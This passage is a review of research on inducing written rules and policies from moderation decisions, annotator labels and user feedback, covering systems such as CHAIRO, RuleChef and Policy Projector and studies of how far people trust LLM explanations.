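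The written rules explain only a small part of this improvement. When the researchers left out the last stage, so that the model compared cases but used no rules, the score fell from 89.2 to 88.0. The comparisons may also be hard to audit, because the finished CHAIRO model generates its comparable cases, and these may not come from real decisions. Xiaohongshu's moderation system, by contrast, can show a reviewer the actual precedents behind a verdict.

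Three people with content moderation experience compared 100 pairs of rules, one from CHAIRO and one written from a single post, without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred CHAIRO's rule in 85% of cases. This is good evidence that similar cases help a proposer write a clearer and more complete rule. It is weaker evidence that the rules match the platform's norm, because nobody compared them with an official policy or with the original moderators' reasons.

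The researchers also gave the rules to a different model, which scored 88.7 with CHAIRO's rules and 75.1 with the single-post rules. This model could have scored well by copying verdicts from CHAIRO's rules, if many of them are like one of the paper's examples. CHAIRO produced that "rule" for a post arguing that discriminating against people with low exam scores does not count as discrimination. It begins "This example indirectly constitutes discrimination", which is a verdict on the post.

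CHAIRO's rules can help a reviewer understand a single decision, but together they don't form a policy. The cycling forum's operator would get a new rule with every post and would have no easy way to tell whether it was consistent with earlier ones.

### What Reddit's moderators removed

*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) scores each phrase from 0 to 1 for how strongly it predicts removal in a particular Reddit community. The scores come from a large archive of decisions, in which the removed comments date from May 2016 to March 2017. The method is included here as a comparison because it does not write free-form rules.

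The researchers trained a separate network for each community on equal numbers of removed and kept comments. They split each comment into two parts at random. The network scored each part independently, and the researchers trained it so that the two scores together predicted whether moderators had removed the comment. The network thus learned to score fragments, so the researchers could then use it to score any phrase.

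| Phrase | Average score | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| "Trump" | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| "holy shit" | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

An auditor can use such a table to compare communities at a glance, but still has to find out what the phrases mean. "Russian" scores high in r/politics because users there accused each other of being Russian spies. Short phrases also miss part of what moderators respond to. Judging comments by their three-word fragments gave an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a network given whole comments.

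Kim and colleagues also asked an older version of ChatGPT to predict removals, first with only the community's name and then with its official rules. The first row of the table gives the average for 97 communities, and the other rows are examples.

| Community | ChatGPT, name only | ChatGPT, official rules | Network trained on removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| r/conspiracy | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
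| r/Games | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| r/fantasyfootball | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

The rules did not improve ChatGPT's predictions on average. They helped in some communities, so they must have made the predictions worse in others. Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the average result. First, about 70% of violations involve content such as insults, hate speech and spam, which ChatGPT already predicted moderators would remove. Second, they argue that the official wording of the more specific rules often doesn't show what moderators actually remove.

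The experiment can't establish this by itself, because the prompts differed in more than the rules. In one, the researchers asked whether moderators would delete the comment, and in the other, whether the rules prohibited it. A model could answer the second question correctly and still fail to predict a lenient moderator's decision. The researchers collected the rules through Reddit's programming interface, so some of the rules may be newer than the removals.

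Missing facts can also make an enforced norm look different from the published one. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "should I use" strongly predicted that a comment would be removed. The community prohibits starting separate threads about one's own team, and people use such phrases to ask about their teams. The moderators may have been enforcing that rule, but the data does not show which thread a comment came from.

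The clearest sign of an unpublished norm is the removal of comments that mention moderators. The researchers had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticising anyone, and 16 of 60 community networks predicted removal for all 50. Among the real comments in the data, moderators in 16% of communities had also removed more than 90% of those that mentioned "mod".

That last figure exaggerates how strict the moderators were, because removed comments make up half of the data but only about 5% of ordinary Reddit traffic. If moderators removed 90% of the comments with a given word in the balanced data, the figure in ordinary traffic would be about 32%, which is still far above 5% but means that most comments mentioning a moderator stayed up. Kim and colleagues warn that the networks may have learned accidental patterns instead of the moderators' intentions. The rule "Remove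 any comment that mentions a moderator" would predict these removals fairly well but would probably misstate the norm.

### Norms about what a community welcomes

Posted rules mostly cover what members must not do, but a community also has norms about what it likes. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise these norms, using 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities in 2016 and 2017. Each model had to distinguish comments in the top 5% of their community's scores (upvotes minus downvotes) from comments below the 70th percentile. The main measure was the chance that the model would rank a random high-scoring comment above a random lower-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.50.

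| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, with three labelled examples | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, with a description of the community | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, with the description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| A small network trained on each community | 0.74 |

With a plain prompt, language models missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short, joking or mildly profane comments as low quality. It seemed to apply one idea of a good comment to every community, although they value different things. In a simpler model that the researchers could inspect, polite and supportive language counted strongly in a comment's favour in advice communities and against it in gaming communities.

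VASTU did not ask models to write rules, and three examples are very few. GPT-4o is also an old model, and votes depend on timing as well as on what people value. Still, the results suggest where a proposer might go wrong. If the cycling forum's members like dry one-line answers, a proposer might read a few popular replies and wrongly write that good replies are thorough and friendly, which no posted rule would contradict.

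### Whether the rule should state the enforced norm or the published one

Suppose the cycling forum's posted rule is "be civil", but its moderators also remove polite complaints about moderators. A proposer that read the removals could write "remove uncivil posts" or "remove complaints about moderators". If the operator never meant to ban complaints, the second rule misstates the norm, however well it predicts the moderators' decisions.

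For an audit, the rule should state the norm that is enforced, including any part that would embarrass the people who enforce it. Fan and colleagues note that Chinese criminal courts often sentence men more harshly than women for comparable offences, although no statute requires this. A proposer could write that sentences depend on the seriousness of the offence, which would be closer to the published law but would hide the disparity an auditor most needs to know about. A model trained on those judgments may well learn the same disparity, and then only the enforced rule would describe the model accurately.

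A rule that a model will follow as an instruction should state what the operator endorses. Copying the sentencing pattern into an instruction would turn a bias that no legislator approved into policy. The published text isn't always the right choice either, since it may be vague or out of date. In r/Games, moderators often removed criticism of game companies. Kim and colleagues suppose that the moderators thought such criticism added nothing to the discussion, but a general rule about civility or quality wouldn't make that obvious. The operator of such a community might want to keep the practice and publish it.

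To find these differences, the operator can have the proposer write a rule from the decisions alone, then compare it with the published text. A proposer that sees the published text first may just repeat it, much as GPT-4o, on several tasks, wrote nearly the same rules regardless of the labels. Where the two differ, the operator can look at the cases that caused the difference, then either change the published text or tell the moderators to decide such cases differently.

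### Rules for individual annotators

People who apply the same text can also disagree. A company that hires annotators to label chatbot answers as safe or unsafe usually settles disagreements by majority vote, which doesn't reveal what caused them. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead use each annotator's labels to learn a separate set of rules for that annotator, which they call an Annotator Policy Model. Like the value profiles that Gemini wrote for individual raters, each Annotator Policy Model describes one person, but it isn't free-form text.

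The rules can only use concepts from a fixed list. To make the list, GPT-4o named safety-related words and phrases in a large set of chatbot conversations, and the researchers merged these into 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition". A program marks which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average. An algorithm then looks for combinations that predict the annotator's labels. A text counts as safe unless at least one rule applies to it. Three of the rules learned from GPT-4o's labels, for example, amount to this:

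- Unsafe if the text involves weaponry.
- Unsafe if it involves explosives.
- Unsafe if it involves both substances and ways of consuming drugs.

A fixed list of concepts prevents some of the failures seen in the court cases, because an algorithm with no concept for taxes can't write a rule about them. But, as in inductive logic programming, the rules can't express a norm that the concepts don't cover. The researchers deliberately excluded rules about what a text lacks, and no rule can make a text count as safer. The cycling forum's norm depends on a missing disclosure, so someone would have to add "advertises without disclosing an interest" as a concept.

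Oesterling and colleagues report over 80% accuracy on labels from language models, but their detailed results are more mixed. On answers about drugs and weapons, the combined rules matched the labels of five models 71% to 83% of the time and caught 47% to 78% of the texts each model had labeled unsafe. Any two of the models agreed on 80% to 90% of texts, so an auditor could often predict one model's labels better from another model's labels than from the rules. Some rules also look accidental. On a second dataset, the rules for both GPT-4o and a small Qwen model classified any text involving vaccination as unsafe.

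In a test with known differences, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one role and drugs as safe in another. They then learned rules from each role's labels and compared the two sets. As expected, the concepts found only in the first set of rules all concerned drugs, and those found only in the second all concerned weapons.

Another test of the rules used edited texts. GPT-4o was given a text that an annotator had called unsafe, along with the concepts that had triggered the rules, and made a small edit meant to reverse the verdict. In one case it turned instructions for posting a bomb into instructions for posting a gift. The rules and the annotator then agreed on most of the edited texts. This is better evidence for the rules than accuracy on ordinary texts, but an edit like the one about the bomb removes everything dangerous at once, so it can't show which concept mattered.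 In other cases GPT-4o only added a note that the text was fictional.

### Misread instructions and different values

The method is most useful for studying human disagreement. In the DICES dataset, 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations between a user and a chatbot. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, and safety experts supplied reference verdicts. Oesterling and colleagues learned rules from each person's labels and from the experts' labels, then looked for rules that appeared only in the person's set. To do this, they added concepts describing what the user and the chatbot each did, such as "user: asks for advice" and "model: changing the subject".

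Some people's extra rules depended on harmful things the user had written, even when the chatbot replied safely. These people had apparently misread the task and judged the whole conversation, so the remedy is clearer instructions. Other people's extra rules concerned replies that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy did not settle whether such replies were acceptable, so the remedy is to decide and write the decision down, as it would be for free samples on the cycling forum.

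To look for differences in values, the researchers learned rules from the majority verdict of each age group, education level, gender and ethnic group. In one conversation the user insisted the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it. Only the millennials' rules covered the combination of a false claim, a kind reply and a change of subject.

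The rules alone can't show whether a disagreement comes from different values or an unclear policy. The flat-Earth reply, for example, also changes the subject, and when individuals disagreed about changing the subject, the researchers treated it as a gap in the policy. They admit the boundary is blurry, because any clarification of a vague policy has to favour somebody's values. They also say their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why.

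A rule's wording can suggest the wrong reason for a disagreement. One rule for college-educated people was about misinformation and applied when the chatbot refused to answer. In the conversation it picked out, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. The groups did disagree about this conversation, but the rule's wording did not describe what they disagreed about. Someone had to read the conversation to learn that, and would have to ask the annotators to learn their reasons.

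## Studies of people who read and edit the rules

An induced rule helps an audit only if reading it lets people predict the system's verdicts better, notice where the rule misstates the norm, or correct the rule. Researchers have tested whether induced rules help people perform tasks, whether people like the tools for writing rules, and whether explanations persuade people to accept wrong answers. They have not yet planted mistakes in induced rules and counted how many readers catch, though operators would probably want that experiment most.

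### Rules that help people finish a task

Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, induced rules from the behaviour of agents that learn by trial and error. The system repeats three steps:

1. The agent attempts a task many times, and each attempt earns a score, called its reward.
2. A language model reads some of the best and worst attempts and writes a rule that separates them, such as "Upon observing RED, take SOUTH".
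3. The agent trains further with the rule as a guide.

In a maze, for example, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in square $s$. When it revises these estimates, it assumes that its next action, in the next square $s'$, will be

$$a' = \arg\max_{a}\,\big[\,Q(s',a) + \lambda \log \pi_{L}(a \mid s')\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_L(a \mid s')$ is the probability that a language model assigns to an action after reading the rule, and $\lambda$ sets the rule's weight. A high enough learned estimate outweighs the rule, so the agent can learn to depart from it. The rule also does not describe most of the agent's skill. A language model that followed the final rules without the learned estimates never solved the maze within the time limit. Someone who read the rule would learn something true about the agent, but not enough to predict its route.

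The first of three studies with people used these mazes. Fifty university students tried to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, seeing only the squares they had already visited. Colours gave clues to the best move, which was south from a red square and north then east from a blue one. One group had no help, another saw a map of the best moves in a different maze with the same colour code, and a third read an induced rule. The rule group took the fewest steps and rated their aid more useful than the map group rated theirs. The map was a weak comparison, because many of its arrows applied only to the other maze.

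Every final rule from the training runs included the clue about red squares, but only 60% included the one about blue squares. A student could therefore receive a correct but incomplete rule, and Srivastava and colleagues did not measure whether anyone noticed.

In the second study, 20 crowdworkers rebuilt pictures of coloured shapes from written descriptions. They were faster and more accurate when the model that wrote the descriptions had followed an induced rule, and 55% preferred those descriptions, but they never saw the rule. In the third study, 12 crowdworkers described photographs of birds for an image generator. Half first read a rule such as "Describe the bird's coloration accurately", and the pictures generated from their descriptions matched the originals better in species and colour.

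These studies show that a good rule can help people, but they didn't test the effect of a bad one. The researchers produced bad rules by telling the language model that the worst attempts were the best, but they gave these rules only to the agents. They argue that a written rule makes a badly chosen reward easier to detect, but also warn that generated rules can create "false trust". The maze study could have begun to test both claims if some of its 50 students had received the bad rules.

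### Fixing a filter you wrote yourself

The 37 people who built comment filters for Wang and colleagues wrote their own rules and prompts, so they knew what they had meant, unlike someone reading an induced rule. Each participant first marked 100 YouTube comments about gun control as "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers a record of what that person wanted removed. Participants then spent 15 minutes building a filter with each method. The table shows the average differences between the finished filters, in percentage points.

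| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with labelled examples | +7.4 (not significant) | +20.5 | +14.1 |
| Prompts compared with keyword rules | −2.3 (not significant) | +23.2 | +10.5 |
| Keyword rules compared with labelled examples | +9.7 | −2.7 (not significant) | +3.6 (not significant) |

Prompts caught far more of the unwanted comments, although overall accuracy hardly differed between the methods. On average, the prompt filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes. Participants kept adding new categories of unwanted comment and seldom narrowed existing ones, because narrowing took more thought. An operator who edits an induced rule in the same way will add cases the rule missed but leave it too broad.

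Wang and colleagues also asked participants to explain one comment that their filter had wrongly removed and one that it had wrongly kept. The researchers had already picked out these mistakes, so the task tested whether people could diagnose an error but not whether they could find one. Participants understood the mistakes of the keyword rules best, but they could not always fix them because a keyword list matches words regardless of context.

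Participants found errors harder to diagnose when they wrote prompts. One could not work out why a prompt against harmful descriptions had removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still kept that comment. The filters ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a newer model would probably make fewer of these errors.

Participants found labelling the least demanding and frustrating method, but no method was a clear favourite overall. One participant with no programming experience distrusted labelling because the comments might all happen to contain the word "Texas", and the system might then learn to remove anything about Texas. This would be the same kind of mistake as the shop-link rule on the cycling forum.

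### When the tool suggests the reason

Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) built *ConstitutionMaker*, a tool that turns a person's reaction to a chatbot's reply into a written principle. The user sees three possible replies and can praise, criticise or rewrite one of them. If the user praises or criticises a reply, a model lists three possible reasons, and the user picks one or writes their own. The model then turns the reason into a principle and adds it to the chatbot's instructions.

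Fourteen professionals at a large technology company, all of whom had written prompts before, used the tool for 20 minutes and a simpler version for another 20 minutes. The simpler version showed one reply at a time and left them to write the principles themselves. The ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Full tool | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Principles written per chatbot | 6.8 | 4.4 |
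| "My rules can effectively guide the bot" | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Ease of turning feedback into rules | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Mental effort | 3.0 | 5.2 |

Twelve of the 14 participants preferred the full tool. Apart from the count of principles, all the figures reflect participants' opinions. The study did not measure how often the chatbots followed the principles, or whether the principles matched what the participants wanted.

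The principles people produced may not always have reflected their own reasons. Of the 95 principles that people produced with the full tool, 45 came from a reason the model had suggested. One participant disliked a reply that named the pizzeria with the best thin crust and gave no other details, but he could not say why. He picked the suggestion that the reply lacked information about the other pizzerias, and said afterwards that the list had given him "at least one of many potential reasons". A single reaction can fit several principles, and people who are unsure of their own reason may adopt the first plausible one they read.

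Another participant praised a travel chatbot for asking about the user's budget. The participant had liked the way it gathered information in general, but the tool produced the principle "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options". The chatbot then asked only about the budget before making a recommendation. The fault was easier to see in the chatbot's behaviour than in the principle's wording.

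People who wrote principles without help were more likely to make them too vague. One wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" but meant that the chatbot should ask about preferences and allergies before planning meals. Vague principles like this often had no effect on the chatbot's replies.

### Experts writing rules about groups of cases

*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) describes Policy Projector, a tool that displays a large set of model outputs as points on a map, with similar outputs close together. The user names and defines a group of cases, called a concept, and a model finds the other cases that belong to it. The user then writes if-then rules about concepts, such as "if a summary contains violence and graphic details, suppress the graphic details". The tool can also suggest new concepts to cover what the existing ones miss, which is the step closest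 to rule induction.

Twelve AI safety experts at Apple each used the tool in a one-hour session. They worked with 400 emails and text messages, most of them written to provoke bad behaviour, and a language model's summary of each. They wrote 24 rules in total. Eleven of the 12 found the tool helpful for writing policy, and all 12 identified possible gaps in the existing policy. Lam and colleagues had no agreed list of gaps to compare these with, so they could not measure how many the experts missed. They acknowledge that the study does not support firm conclusions about outcomes.

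A rule format can force an expert to misstate a norm. In one case, the expert wanted the system to warn users about threats instead of blocking them, because someone in danger needs to know about a threat. The rule was meant to cover any threat with at least one of violent content, graphic violence or interpersonal violence. But the tool could join concepts only with "and", so the written rule covered only threats with all three. The expert noticed the error and asked for an "or", which Lam and colleagues later added. Someone who had not written the rule might easily have missed the error.

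Experts can also use the same word for different norms. Two of them each created a concept called "bullying", but one defined it as abuse directed at an individual to make them feel bad, and the other as content that affects the user's mental health. Both would have accepted a rule that said "block bullying" until they saw how it was applied.

Lam and colleagues separately tested the tool's accuracy. For ten of the experts' concepts, the model found 99% of the cases that belonged, but only 67% of the cases it matched were correct. An expert who approved a definition without checking the matches could therefore approve a rule that applied to many unintended cases. To test the tool's suggestions, they repeatedly hid 8 of the 18 categories in a labelled dataset. On average, one run recovered 40% of the hidden categories, and three runs together recovered 73%.

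### Repairing a rule with one sentence

RuleChef, the system that learned text-matching patterns from court judgments, gives the reader the wording of each rule, the number of held-out passages it matched, and the share of those matches that were correct. For example, one pattern looks for people's initials, and only 35% of its 17 matches were correct, so a reader knows to examine it even if the pattern looks reasonable.

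Kovács and colleagues also corrected two rules with one sentence of feedback each, but these corrections helped much less than the one to the pattern for quantities. F1 rose from 45.4 to 48.8 for identifying codes and from 53.4 to 54.0 for people's names, which is little more than the variation between repeated runs. The whole repair took 92 seconds. This is evidence that an expert can sometimes fix a fault quickly after finding it, but the researchers recruited no users and did not test how often other people would find the faults.

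RuleChef also checks the repairs users request against held-out text. This check could block a correct repair if the held-out verdicts contain the same mistake as the rule. If the cycling forum's moderators had wrongly removed newcomers' questions for years, the operator would need to correct those old verdicts as well as the rule.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

An operator may approve an induced rule because it is well written. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied how persuasive explanations are when they accompany answers to difficult exam questions. The participants were high-school graduates who could follow an explanation in maths, physics or chemistry but usually could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.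 The five groups had 25 people each.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |

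Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures support this only weakly. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 such judgements per group, and the model's full reasoning did not raise it at all. The clearer effect was that people accepted right answers more often. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer, but even the 11-point difference from the one-sided argument is uncertain in groups of this size.

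Participants judged the model's answers less accurately when they rated its full reasoning as helpful. They accepted 87% of these answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they rated the reasoning as unhelpful. People may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer, so the rating need not have caused the mistakes. The result is still a reason not to treat users' satisfaction with a rule-writing tool as evidence that they catch errors.

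Other studies also find that explanations can mislead. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including its wrong ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. When their first choice was wrong and the AI was right, people who saw a text explanation switched 77% of the time if they had no experience with AI and 51% of the time if they did. Text seemed to be the most convincing kind of explanation for inexperienced people, whether the AI was right or wrong.

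All of these studies concern explanations of single answers. An operator reading an induced rule has one advantage, because the rule is meant to express the operator's own norm and a clear mismatch should stand out. But the operator also has to imagine cases that have not come up yet, and fluent wording gives little help with that.

### Showing people where the rules disagree

The two-sided explanations suggest also asking the model for the case against any induced rule. For the forum's account-age rule, the model could point to the newcomer's question about a puncture.

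A tool could also show the operator posts that two candidate rules classify differently. In theory, these posts eliminate wrong rules fastest. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Seeing conflicting results from two rules might prompt similar doubt, though the study did not test this.

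*Specifications* (2024) proposes a version of this for instructions to language models. A model writes several programs from the same instruction, and the user sees how they differ. If one program treats "Apple" and "apple" as the same word and another does not, the user learns that they need to state in the instruction whether capitals matter. The tool could also suggest the missing clause. The paper is a design proposal, so it gives no evidence that users would write better instructions.

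*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) starts from cases that different models label differently under the same codebook, the written instructions for labelling texts. A model turns these cases into six questions for each label, including how to handle borderline cases that the codebook does not clearly cover. Experts are asked for rules that apply to many similar cases, so they do not have to settle each disputed text separately. A model then uses their answers to revise the codebook.

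On the cycling forum, one such question might be whether a member who received a free pump has an interest to disclose. But the method depends on the models disagreeing. If every model treated the forum's rule as a ban on all shop links, they would agree that the newcomer's helpful link breaks it, and nobody would ask the operator about it.

### Tools that operators can use now

Operators can already download two of these systems. Apple has released the code for Policy Projector, and RuleChef is available under an open licence. Policy Projector shows the cases behind each rule and lets users quickly test a new one. RuleChef produces rules that run without a language model and that a person can correct in plain English. The published evaluations measure how well the software suggests concepts, matches cases and extracts information, and what 12 experts thought of Policy Projector. Neither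 system's evaluation reports how often users approve a wrong rule.

RuleChef can also learn from a model that is already in service, without any human labels. It treats each of the model's responses as an example and writes rules to reproduce them. After observing 50 responses to bank customers' queries, it had 40 rules that covered about half of a test set, with a precision of 96%. An operator could read those rules to learn how the model handles routine queries, but not how it handles the queries the rules don't cover.

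Most advice on written policies is for people writing them from scratch. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) draw on their experience running safety teams at OpenAI and Meta to recommend defining every important term, splitting broad categories into narrow ones, and listing what each category includes and excludes. They also advise putting the most common categories first, because a model tends to assign a post to the first category that fits. The order of the categories can therefore change a verdict, which an operator reading the policy might not realise. Willner and Chakrabarti give no accuracy figures for these techniques.

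They concede that policies written this way can be so repetitive that people find them hard to read. In their own sample policy on hate speech, the last clause in the list of what the most serious category includes is an exclusion, for threats to exterminate an unprotected group such as a profession. It is worded almost the same as the clause before it, so a reader could easily take it for another inclusion. If a proposer wrote an induced rule in this style to suit the executor, the operator would have to find mistakes like this one in several pages of near-identical sentences.
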